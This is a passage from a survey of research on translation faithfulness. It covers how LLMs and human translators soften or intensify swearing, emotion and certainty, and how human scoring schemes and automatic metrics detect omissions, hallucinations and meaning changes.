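All the models with measured rates date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since replaced them, and the newer models may have higher or lower rates.

### Swearing and insults

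If LLMs avoided offensive words more than people do, comparisons with human translators should show it. The few small studies available are mixed.

*A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* covers the swearing in two English-language films. The professional subtitles most often deleted it. ChatGPT most often translated a taboo expression with another taboo expression, and changing the prompt made little difference. The researchers regard this as a weakness of ChatGPT, because the subtitles suited Indonesian norms better. ChatGPT could score higher than the subtitles if the same translations were judged on faithfulness.

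*Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* is less favorable to LLMs, concluding that ChatGPT and DeepSeek tend to neutralize or weaken the original. It compares their translations of expressions from Nawal El Saadawi's novel *Woman at Point Zero*, which deals with violence against women in Egypt, with the published human translation. The article gives the sample as 20 expressions in some places and 50 in others. On a quality scale based on MQM, the human translation scored 99.78%, ChatGPT 98.97% and DeepSeek 98.12%.

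The eight examples discussed give only limited support for this. In one, a man beats the narrator and shouts an insult, which the human translator rendered as "slut, bitch". DeepSeek wrote "You wretched woman", and ChatGPT's literal version was also milder. In another, the human translator softened the text by leaving out that the narrator was not wearing a bra, while both models kept this detail. Most of the models' other errors were plain mistranslations or additions. DeepSeek, for example, began a description of a nipple with "In his dream", probably because "nipple" and "his dream" differ by only two dots in Arabic script.

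Human subtitlers also soften a great deal. The same article reviews a study of 512 swearwords in three American films, which Arabic fan subtitlers preferred to replace or omit, and another of 40 expressions in *Training Day*, where omission and euphemism were the most common choices. In a third study, of 270 taboo words in *Gran Torino*, the main method was reduction. Subtitles from Arabic into English were more direct. Among 284 sexually sensitive expressions, mostly from two Netflix series, literal translation and cultural substitution were the most common. The audience therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the translator is a human or a machine.

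LLMs can also tone down words that aren't taboo. In *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, GDELT gives the example of "Bidenomics" becoming "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack sound neutral. GDELT does not report how often this happens.

### Emotional intensity and certainty

Software can measure emotion across a whole text, not just in its insults. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared Italian versions of 121 segments of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. They used an Italian word list that scores how closely each word relates to eight basic emotions. Emotion words made up 33.3% of the human translation, 33.0% of GPT-3.5's, 32.7% of GPT-4's and 31.4% of the version by Mistral, the weakest model in the test.

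The models seemed to differ more from the human translation at its most emotional points. Castaldo and colleagues picked the 20 sentences with the highest intensity in the human translation and counted how often each model's intensity was within one standard deviation of the human's. GPT-3.5 did so five times, and GPT-4 and Mistral six times each. The paper gives these counts as 38% and 46%, which would be correct for 13 sentences but not for 20. After professional translators edited the output, the count rose to eight for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4 but fell to four for Mistral.

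This is weak evidence of softening. The researchers chose the sentences because one version scored unusually high on them, so almost any other version, even a second human translator's, would tend to score lower. A model could also miss the target by being too intense. The researchers did not compare the translations with Atwood's English or ask readers whether they noticed a difference.

The same study found the opposite tendency in a larger test. An LLM and an NMT system translated about a million tokens of amateur science fiction from Italian into English, and both translations contained more emotion words than the source. However, the word list in this test was made for English and later extended to Italian, so it may simply cover more of the English words.

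Translations can also change how certain a claim sounds. If "may cause" becomes "causes", the author appears to claim more than the evidence supports. The best recent figures come from rewriting within English rather than from translation. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five LLMs paraphrase or adapt 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The level of certainty changed in 30% to 49% of the outputs on average, depending on the model, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. One report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

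Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests", so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary reports. The judge was also an LLM. It matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but people agreed only weakly with each other about which of two texts sounded more certain (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

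Distortion increased when the models always chose the most likely word, as many translation systems do. It also built up as medical text was repeatedly paraphrased. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. A report that someone translates, polishes and then summarizes could drift in the same way. But a translator has less freedom to rephrase than a model that rewrites English, and these percentages are not error rates for translation, where direct measurements are scarce.

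### Toxicity added to harmless text

Systems sometimes make harmless text offensive, which researchers call added toxicity. *Seamless* (2023), a Meta paper on speech translation, defines it as toxic output from an input that contained nothing toxic, and treats it as a critical error. Added toxicity can make a polite person appear abusive, while softening an insult misrepresents how angry the speaker was.

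Some of this material comes from hallucinations, such as the toxic passages that Guerreiro and colleagues traced to mismatched web data. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), which covers 164 languages, found toxic output more often where the source text contributed little to the translation and the output was unstable. This link was strongest in the languages with the most toxic output.

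Added toxicity is rare in general text. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports an average of 0.15% on a standard set of recorded sentences. For speech-to-text translation, the rate was 0.21% from English and 0.11% into English.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports a newer test in 207 languages. Its method starts with a classifier that gives each text a raw toxicity score z. The classifier may score one language higher than another across the board, so the researchers subtract the average score μ for the language before they compare the two texts:

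Δ = (z_target − μ_target) − (z_source − μ_source)

They flag a translation if Δ exceeds a set threshold and the classifier gives the target text more than a 20% probability of being toxic. Suppose a source scores −5 in a language that averages −4, and its translation scores −1 in a language that averages −3. The source is 1 below its language's average and the translation is 2 above its own, so Δ is 2 − (−1) = 3. A raw score of −1 corresponds to a probability of about 27%, so they would flag this translation if the threshold were below 3.

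A flag is only a warning, because a translation with a 27% probability of being toxic is quite likely to be harmless. The researchers conclude that their own systems and the others they compared reliably keep the source's level of toxicity. The same formula could also help measure softening, since a strongly negative Δ would be a sign of it. This would require a collection of offensive source texts, because a general test set contains little toxicity that a translation could soften.

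### When softening is justified

Words with the same meaning can differ in how much they offend, so a literal translation of a mild swearword may shock viewers more than the original did. Subtitles also have to be short, and broadcasters and streaming platforms have rules about language. A subtitler who drops a swearword under these rules is following the translation brief, and viewers can often tell from the actor's voice that something is missing. The loss is greater when viewers would have learned something about a character from the swearing.

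These reasons do not apply when readers need to know exactly what someone said. In evidence or testimony, the offensive words may be the most important part. A woman who repeats an attacker's threat has not threatened anyone, and a milder translation makes her account sound less serious. Softening the insults in El Saadawi's novel causes a similar problem, because they show how men treat the narrator.

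Content moderators also need the full force of a post, since a softened threat may look like a complaint. *Translate, then Detect* measured how often a detector ranks a random abusive post above a random harmless one. For Spanish posts, a detector using GPT-4o's English translations did so 91% of the time, compared with 92% for a detector trained on similar Spanish posts. The translations kept enough hostility for software to recognize, although some posts may still have become milder. In Hindi, Tamil and several other languages, neither approach did better than chance.

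Users can ask the system to keep offensive wording. *CREST* (2025), a project on multilingual safety filters, used a prompt requesting "faithful translations regardless of the formality or sensitivity of the content", but acknowledges that a translated text may still seem more or less toxic than the original. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used examples and prompts chosen with human help to translate abuse from Singlish, Singapore's informal English, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. More of the toxic wording survived, but the paper warns that implied insults may still be lost. A prompt also cannot switch off a separate filter that blocks the request.

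A translation service can suit both moderators and family audiences by translating the words in full and then applying a filter that marks whatever it hides. Readers who need the unfiltered translation then know to ask for it.

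## How human evaluators score faithfulness

An evaluator who compares *Ce salaud m'a menti* with "That man lied to me" can see that the insult is gone. How much this lowers the translation's score depends on the scoring method. With some methods, the evaluator gives an overall impression, while with others, the evaluator marks each error. Most methods produce a single number that reflects both lost meaning and awkward wording.

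### From overall ratings to marked errors

An early method gave each translation two ratings: adequacy, for how much of the meaning comes through, and fluency, for how well the text reads. White, O'Connell and O'Mara describe its use by the US defense research agency ARPA in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (1994). English speakers rated both qualities from 1 to 5. For fluency, they saw only the machine translation. For adequacy, they compared it piece by piece with a professional translation, so they did not need to know the source language, but they could not notice anything the professional translator had left out.

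Direct Assessment replaced the two ratings with one number from 0 to 100. It is quick, but some annotators are stricter than others, so organisers have often rescaled the scores:

z = (x − m) / s

The rescaled score is the original score minus the annotator's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that annotator's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10, a score of 70 becomes 1 from an annotator who averages 60 and −1 from one who averages 80. The rescaled score still does not separate points lost for meaning from points lost for style.

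Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires evaluators to point to the errors:

1. The annotator compares the source with the translation and highlights each error.
2. The annotator gives the error a type, such as "accuracy: mistranslation" or "fluency: grammar".
3. The annotator gives it a severity, usually minor or major.
4. Software converts each error into penalty points and adds them up.

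The usual weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) by Freitag and colleagues. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to count as a translation.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. The annotator marks each error as minor or major without naming its type, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the 2025 WMT competition and MQM for the other two. They expect ESA scores to be more reliable than Direct Assessment scores because annotators choose a number just after marking the errors.

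The newest version shows several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also describes what each range of scores means. A score of 85 or more means the translation transfers the meaning completely and sounds perfectly natural. A score between 45 and 60 means it conveys the main ideas with noticeable inaccuracies or omissions, and a score of 20 or less means it violates the meaning or is largely missing or incoherent. A fluent sentence that reverses the source's meaning is hard to place on this scale, because it sounds natural enough for a top score but violates the meaning, which calls for a score of 20 or less.

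### Why equal scores can hide unequal harm

The table below compares two translations of the French sentence *Selon son avocat, le ministre n'a pas menti aux députés hier* ("According to his lawyer, the minister did not lie to the deputies yesterday"). One drops "not", and the other keeps the meaning but contains five clumsy phrases. In the last column, each major error deducts 10 points and each minor error deducts 2.5. WMT (2026) adopted these weights for turning the errors marked by software into a score out of 100.

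| Translation | Errors | MQM penalty | WMT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to his lawyer, the minister lied to the deputies yesterday. | 1 major | 1 × 5 = 5 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| As per the saying of the lawyer of him, the minister did not do a lie towards the deputies in the day of yesterday. | 5 minor | 5 × 1 = 5 | 100 − 12.5 = 87.5 |

MQM gives both sentences the same penalty, and the WMT formula gives a better score to the fluent one, in which a lawyer accuses the client. That sentence would leave a reader certain of something false, while the clumsy one would be harder to read but still convey the right information.

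The same problem affects averages over a whole test. In the 2025 results for Japanese to Chinese, the human translation scored −3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −4.4 (WMT prints MQM penalties as negative numbers). The 0.9-point gap could come from one extra major error in every five or six passages, or from almost one extra minor error in each. The official ranking gives only the combined score, but MQM annotators record the type of each error, so evaluators could also publish a separate total for accuracy errors. That total would be 5 for the reversed sentence and 0 for the clumsy one.

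Omissions are also hard to mark, because an annotator cannot highlight missing words. WMT's 2026 format for error-detecting software therefore has a separate field for omissions, with the values none, minor and major. The field allows one value per passage, so a translation that drops three important phrases gets the same entry as one that drops only one.

### Marking critical errors separately

Adding a third severity, "critical", can give the two sentences different scores. Some MQM scoring schemes give a critical error 25 points, so the reversed sentence would have a penalty of 25 and the clumsy one would stay at 5.

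Evaluators can also ignore ordinary errors and ask only whether a translation contains a critical one. WMT tried this in 2021 with 10,000 translations from English, but the three professionals who checked each one often disagreed. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, tried again with a smaller set and better-trained annotators. They define a critical error as a drastic change of meaning that can mislead and may have consequences for someone's health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or finances. Their seven categories are:

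- toxicity
- health and safety risks
- names
- negation or sentiment
- numbers, dates, times and units
- instructions
- any other critical change

The dropped "not" belongs in the negation category. The toxicity category covers abuse that a translation removes as well as abuse it adds, so a softened insult can also be a critical error.

Three translators for each target language checked machine translations of 100 English comments from Wikipedia. Half the comments contained misspellings, abbreviations or similar features that tend to cause translation errors, so the results do not show how common critical errors are. The table gives the translators' average agreement on whether a sentence contained a critical error, and their overall agreement on the error's category (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

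| Target language | Is there a critical error? | Which category? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Training seems to have helped annotators agree. The annotator who attended a training session and the one who asked for clarification agreed at 0.91 in Italian and 0.84 in Arabic. Each agreed less with the third annotator, who had only the written guidelines (0.64 to 0.70). The Chinese figures may be too high, because Al Sharou and Specia suspect two of the annotators worked together.

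Whether an error is critical also depends on what the reader will do with the translation. A wrong date matters in an appointment letter but hardly at all in an anecdote. An annotator who sees a comment in isolation has to guess how it will be used. Some medical studies avoid part of this problem by having clinicians rate the possible harm.

### Telling a mistranslation from an invention

MQM annotators record the type of each error, so they have to decide whether a wrong word is a mistranslation or an invention. They can apply *HalOmi*'s test of whether anything in the source could have led to the wrong words. ESA annotators do not have to make this decision because they do not record error types.

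In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators highlight the wrong words in the translation and, where possible, the matching words in the source. The annotators then corrected the translation with as few changes as they could. Their corrections help show how they judged each error, since an annotator who replaces a phrase has treated it as a mistranslation, while one who deletes it has treated it as an addition.

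How an annotator classifies an error can change the score. If a system turns "the deputies" into "the voters", one annotator could mark a single major mistranslation, for 5 points. Another could mark two major errors, the omission of the deputies and the invention of the voters, for 10 points. Guidelines can settle such cases, but they differ. Al Sharou and Specia count text left in the source language as a mistranslation, whereas the HalloMTBench test set counts it as a hallucination.

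### How much annotators disagree

In the 2025 competition, all the annotators for a language pair scored one shared set of passages, so Kocmi and colleagues could measure how closely the annotators' scores correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. Correlations ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. English to Chinese, with 39 experienced annotators, reached only 0.23.

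Annotators can agree closely without reading carefully. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and several scored below 5 out of 100. Annotators can agree on such failures without checking any facts. In English to Ukrainian, where the correlation was 0.64, annotators spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word. That is about the time it takes to read one text at an ordinary pace, and they had two to compare. Across all the languages, however, Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict agreement.

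Zouhar and colleagues found that when two professional translators scored the same English-to-Japanese translation, their scores differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the procedure and the group of annotators. A difference of 20 points is enough to move a translation from "good" to "acceptable". When the same person scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 6 to 14 points.

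Showing three translations at once reduced the average difference between annotators from 20 points to 17, and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. The side-by-side view could also help annotators notice omissions, since a missing "yesterday" is easier to spot when the other two translations include it. But annotators marked fewer errors this way, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so their closer agreement may not mean they caught more.

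Some of the error annotations in the 2025 Serbian results appear to have been wrong. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator rechecked them and found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages that annotators had marked as errors. Some annotators had highlighted every word of a passage because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then given it anywhere from 10 to 90 points. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions. Claude 4 and one online service did notably worse than in the official evaluation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better than the human translation.

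### Human translations as the standard

Many evaluations treat a professional translation as the correct answer, whether human raters do the scoring, as in the ARPA tests, or software compares the texts. But professional translators also leave out repetition, explain references and make mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the agencies translating for WMT do not necessarily check their work as thoroughly as the translators of sworn documents or published books do.

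The translators may also have worked from a more accurate source text. For the Czech speech recordings in 2025, they watched the video and corrected the automatic transcript before translating it. Anyone who compared their translations with the uncorrected transcript would find apparent additions and omissions that are really corrections.

The 2026 competition moved further from using independent human translations as the standard. In describing the main task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output rather than translate from scratch, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. For some of those pairs, software chose a machine translation to serve as a "pseudo-reference". Editing saves work, but an omission in the machine's draft can remain if the editor misses it.

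### How the best systems compare with human translators

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the professional translation or better in 10 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The size and direction of the gap varied widely. These are some of the ESA scores:

| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
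| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The scores are not comparable between languages because different people gave them. The Maasai row is also a reason for caution about the scale itself. A professional translation scored under 10, so either the translation was nearly useless or the annotators were extremely strict.

Even the ranking of translations within one language can change with the annotators. In the official 2025 results, the human translation into Japanese clearly ranked first. When Zouhar and colleagues had other professionals score it alongside nine of the machine translations, it ranked between third and fifth, depending on how many translations were on the screen. Their test covered 97 passages from news, social media and video. It left out fiction, which may explain part of the change.

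None of these ESA results show what share of errors concern accuracy, because annotators did not record error types. Severity is the nearest substitute. WMT's 2026 guidelines define a major error as one that confuses the meaning, misrepresents the source or violates the message. In 2025, across all the systems evaluated, annotators marked 0.2 major errors per passage (usually about 100 words or a little longer) in Japanese, 1.7 in Icelandic and 2.0 in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. These rates do not represent ordinary text, because the organisers chose much of the text for its difficulty and had people score the half on which the systems' translations differed most.

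The 2026 campaign used side-by-side scoring and counted a failure to follow the instructions supplied with a text as a translation error. It also included two kinds of human translation alongside the machine systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked all the entries with an LLM judge. Human-edited machine translations came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many of the machine systems. Editing may produce more polished work, or the judge may penalize human translators for moving away from the structure of the source. The FACET researchers say only human judgments can settle which explanation is right.

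### Testing what readers understand

A comprehension test measures what readers learn from a translation, whereas the methods above all ask an evaluator to judge the text. Someone who knows the source writes questions about its content, and people who have seen only the translation try to answer them. ARPA used multiple-choice questions of this kind alongside its adequacy and fluency ratings.

Such a test would separate the two sentences about the minister without anyone having to decide how heavily to penalize a missing "not". If readers were asked whether the lawyer defended the minister, those who read the clumsy translation would answer correctly, and those who read the fluent one would not.

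However, a test detects only the losses its questions cover. If no question asks when the minister spoke to the deputies, a missing "yesterday" goes unnoticed. Readers can also guess correct answers from general knowledge. Softened wording is especially likely to be missed, since readers would answer "no" to "Was the minister honest?" whether the translation says the minister "lied" or "was not fully open". Error marking can find changes nobody thought to ask about, so the two approaches work best together.

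Thellmann and colleagues recently found evidence that marked errors affect readers' answers, although the readers were LLMs. They studied English exam questions that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Some errors of a word or two made a question unanswerable or changed its answer. In Danish, a question about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time. In French, the answer "Wrong", a moral judgment, became *Faux*, which means factually false. In Slovenian, feet became meters, which made the calculation wrong.

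The models' accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower when a translation contained a marked error, after the researchers allowed for faults in the English questions and for whether the model could answer the English version. The loss may be different for people, who might notice that a question makes no sense and work out what it should have been. LLMs also marked the errors for this analysis, and even the best of them often disagreed with professional translators about which words were wrong.

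## How software detects changes of meaning

An annotator needed 54 seconds per passage even with the fastest procedure that Zouhar and colleagues tested. Nobody can check a trillion words a month at that pace, so software does most of the checking.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A scoring program rates the whole translation, here at 25 out of 100, while an error detector marks the wrong words, "I" and "Spanish". Some programs compare the translation with a human one, called the reference. Quality estimation needs no reference, so it can also check a text that nobody has translated before.

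| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, chrF) | Translation and reference | A score |
| Learned scores (COMET, xCOMET, MetricX) | Translation, usually the source, sometimes a reference | A score, sometimes error spans |
| Average log-probability | The translation model's probability for each word | A confidence score |
| Source contribution | The translation model's internal activity | The influence of each source word |
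| Embedding similarity | Source and translation | A similarity score |
| Two-way entailment | Source and translation | One probability for each direction |
| Word alignment | Source and translation | Links between words |
| Question answering | Source and back-translation | Pairs of answers to compare |
| LLM judge | Source, translation and instructions | Errors with severities, or a score |

### Overlap with a human translation

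BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so "lie" earns some credit for resembling "lied". Suppose the reference is "The minister lied to the deputies yesterday":

| Translation | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
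|---|---|---|
| The minister lied to the voters yesterday. | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Yesterday the minister told the deputies a lie. | 5 of 8 | 2 of 7 |

The mistranslation scores higher because it changes only one word, and BLEU gives that word no more weight than any other. A missing "not" lowers the score just as little.

A poor reference translation makes these scores less reliable. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which human evaluators had ranked the reference first with pairs in which they had ranked it in the middle. For BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics, agreement with human rankings was 0.14 to 0.16 lower where the reference was poor, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They also estimate that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points for there to be an 80% chance that human evaluators would also find a significant difference. In Lai and Li's experiment, the full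 translation brief scored only 2.2 points lower than the plain request.

### Scores learned from human ratings

COMET-22 is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. Its developers trained it on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. COMETKiwi does the same without a reference. xCOMET also marks the parts of the translation that contain errors. MetricX, from Google, can work with or without a reference, and its 2025 version uses an LLM as its base.

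These programs can recognize a good paraphrase that BLEU would penalize. But they learn from ratings that mix meaning with style, and they do worse on languages and kinds of text missing from their training. Lavie and colleagues report on a competition in which research teams wrote test examples to expose weaknesses in automatic evaluation. The teams could still fool it with fluent text that was irrelevant to the source. In the same competition, chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics agreed better with human scores for individual passages than the trained metrics and LLMs did. The organizers found this surprising and have not fully explained it.

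They also tested whether programs could spot catastrophic translations, meaning those that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. The measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of real errors caught):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For English to Egyptian Arabic, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 98% and the best programs 84%. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. A program that flagged every translation would therefore have 60% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 75%. One baseline that reads only the source scored 76%, and Claude 4, an LLM that read the translations, scored 77%.

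### The translation model's own confidence

A translation model assigns a probability to each word it writes, so its operator can check how confident it was. The usual measure is the average log-probability of the words in the translation, including the stop marker. Contrastive conditioning uses the same score to find omissions. The table gives this score, C, for two translations of *Il a menti hier*, using the same invented probabilities as before. The closer C is to zero, the more confident the model was. The last two columns are for a model trained on text in which more politicians "misspoke".

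| Translation | Word probabilities | C | With more "misspoke" in training | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He lied yesterday | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.21 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | −0.31 |
| He misspoke yesterday | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 1 | −0.38 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | −0.26 |

With the first set of probabilities, low confidence correctly identifies the softened sentence, but with the second set that sentence gets the better score. The measure can detect when a model was uncertain, but not when it has learned to assign a higher probability to the wrong word.

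Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, describe the same weakness in translation from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, into English. The model was trained on little Sinhala and a great deal of English, so it can produce a highly probable English sentence while almost ignoring the source. They trained a separate detector on about 10,500 English sentences paired with their Sinhala sources, after corrupting roughly half of the English sentences with changes such as swapped names, altered numbers and inserted antonyms. On about 3,000 other sentences, the detector scored 0.97 at telling corrupted sentences from intact ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed or shuffled the Sinhala source, the score fell to chance, so the detector was comparing the two texts and not just detecting odd English. But the training labels did not cover omissions, and the corruptions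 were artificial. Vamvas and Sennrich's omission detector, which was also trained on artificial errors, missed most real omissions.

Other methods use more of the translation model's internal workings to estimate how much each source word influenced each output word. If the source as a whole had little influence, the output may be a hallucination, and if a single source word had little influence, the translation may have left it out. For example, these methods should show that *hier* had almost no influence on "He lied".

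These measurements require access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial services lack. A low total is also an uncertain sign of hallucination, as the experiment on damaged English sentences showed.

### Comparing the two meanings

Embedding programs turn a sentence into a long list of numbers and are trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar lists, whatever the language. Software usually treats two lists as vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An invented passage about a different subject changes the list a great deal, but replacing "its" with "North Korea's" hardly changes it.

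A large distance doesn't prove an error either. *From Outliers to Errors* compared English translations of Pali passages, using embeddings to measure how far each LLM translation lay from the average of three human translations of the same passage. The researchers divided this distance by the human translations' average distance from the same point, so a "drift" of 1 means the LLM translation was about as far from the average as the human ones typically were. Among translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2, about 80% were valid variations and 7.9% had a major error. Above 3, the share with a major error was 51.6%. Drift is therefore useful for deciding which passages a person should check first.

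Entailment programs estimate whether one sentence follows from another. Testing whether the translation follows from the source can reveal additions and mistranslations. Finding omissions and softening also requires testing whether the source follows from the translation.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the reverse test. If the source is "it is cold and wet", the paper counts "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination but not "it is cold". The researchers had entailment software and several LLMs pick which of two translations of a source contained a hallucination. The entailment software did best from French to English, and an LLM did best in the other three directions. Choosing the worse of two translations is easier than the usual task of judging a single translation that may be perfectly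 good. Entailment software may also reject a good idiomatic translation, such as "speak of the devil" for a sentence about Cao Cao, because it does not follow literally from the source.

Word alignment, the basis of Vasileva and Sim's CheckAlign, finds words that have no counterpart in the other language. It is poor at detecting counterparts with the wrong meaning. For example, *menti* and "misspoke" occupy the same place in their sentences, so an alignment program would probably link them and report no error.

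### Questions and back-translation

Software can also automate the comprehension tests that evaluators give to human readers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat's *AskQE* (2025) works roughly like this:

1. An LLM writes questions that the source text answers.
2. Translation software turns the translation back into the source language.
3. An LLM answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
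4. The program compares the answers.

Suppose *Le ministre a menti aux députés hier* has become "The minister lied to the deputies". One question would be when the minister lied. The answer is "yesterday" in the source but is missing from the back-translation. A user who knows no English can see from this what the translation left out, but could not see it from a score of 82 out of 100.

However, the check misses whatever the questions don't cover, and it can easily miss softened wording. It also helps the sender of a message more than its reader. A French speaker writing to an English landlord can compare the answers, but the landlord would need to understand the French to do the same.

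Many people skip the questions and just read the back-translation. If it matches what they wrote, they assume that the translation is right. The examples below, with back-translations that a system might plausibly produce, show why this is unsafe:

| English original | French translation | Back-translation | Is the French right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have other fish to fry today. | *J'ai d'autres poissons à frire aujourd'hui.* | I have other fish to fry today. | No, it is only about frying fish |
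| I am glad that you agree. (to a close friend) | *Je suis content que vous soyez d'accord.* | I am glad that you agree. | No, it is too formal |
| Speak of the devil! | *Quand on parle du loup !* | When we speak of the wolf! | Yes, this is the French idiom |

Back-translation misses an idiom that was translated literally, because the second system can reverse it word for word. It also misses mistakes in formality, because English "you" doesn't mark formality. The second system may turn clumsy or ungrammatical French into good English, since it is trained to write natural English. A strange back-translation may also result entirely from the second system's errors.

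Back-translation is more useful for finding missing or invented details. If "yesterday" is missing from the French, the second system is unlikely to put it back by chance. A sender who checks the names, numbers, dates and negations in a back-translation can catch some serious errors, but finding no errors does not show that a French reader would understand the message as intended.

### How the older methods compared on HalOmi

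*HalOmi* tested many of these methods on the same data. Researchers at Meta had a small NMT model from 2022 translate in 18 directions, between English and eight other languages and between Spanish and Yoruba. The model rarely hallucinated, so they used eight existing measures to find suspicious output. They then combined the worst cases, a random sample, and a sample weighted toward suspicious translations. Professional translators marked the hallucinated and omitted words. In every direction, at least 3% of the translations had a hallucination and at least 17% had an omission. Ordinary text would have far fewer of these errors, because many of the translations were selected for being suspicious.

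The researchers scored each detector by how often it identified the worse of two translations with different degrees of error. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The best hallucination detectors scored 0.89 for high-resource languages and 0.79 for low-resource ones.

- Average log-probability gave the most stable results across directions.
- BLASER 2.0-QE, the program that Tang and colleagues later used to train a model against hallucinations, matched the best methods in high-resource languages and beat them in low-resource ones.
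- Two-way entailment worked well for omissions in high-resource languages but fell close to chance in low-resource ones.
- A detector that looked for unusual attention patterns inside the model was near chance, although it had done well in an earlier study of a single language pair.
- The best way to find omissions was to measure how much the model had used each source word.

BLASER may have had an advantage because the sentences were chosen using scores from some of its rivals, but not from BLASER itself. The sample therefore probably included faithful translations that those rivals had wrongly scored as suspicious.

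A year later, *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on 16 of the directions. The task was only to detect whether each translation contained a hallucination, scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B beat BLASER by 0.16 on average in high-resource languages, but in low-resource languages the best LLM, Claude Sonnet, did only about as well as BLASER. On translations from Yoruba to Spanish, BLASER and six of the new methods scored close to 0.

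Some of these results are based on very few errors. In the English–Russian set, seven of the 148 translations contained a hallucination. A program that never flagged a hallucination would have been right 95% of the time, which is why the researchers didn't use simple accuracy.

The dataset *HAT*, which Chatterjee and colleagues published in July 2026, should allow more reliable comparisons. It has about 8,000 to 10,000 samples for each of its 38 language pairs, with separate portions of each pair for training and testing detectors. Professional translators marked the hallucinated spans.

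### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the source and the translation, following instructions much like those for a human annotator. It can return a score, or a list of errors with their severity and a short reason for each. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a judge that runs GPT-4.1 mini three times. One run compares the translation with the source for accuracy. The other two use only the translation, and check its grammar and whether names stay consistent. In an article about a Czech workshop that once made metal files, the accuracy run caught a German phrase that had turned the file-making tradition into a "tradition of pilgrims", an error that a check of the German alone would probably have missed.

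The instructions given to an LLM judge affect which errors it flags. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) reports that a short list of error types can make an LLM miss real errors, while a long one tends to produce false alarms. Its method therefore chooses the length of the list separately for each translation.

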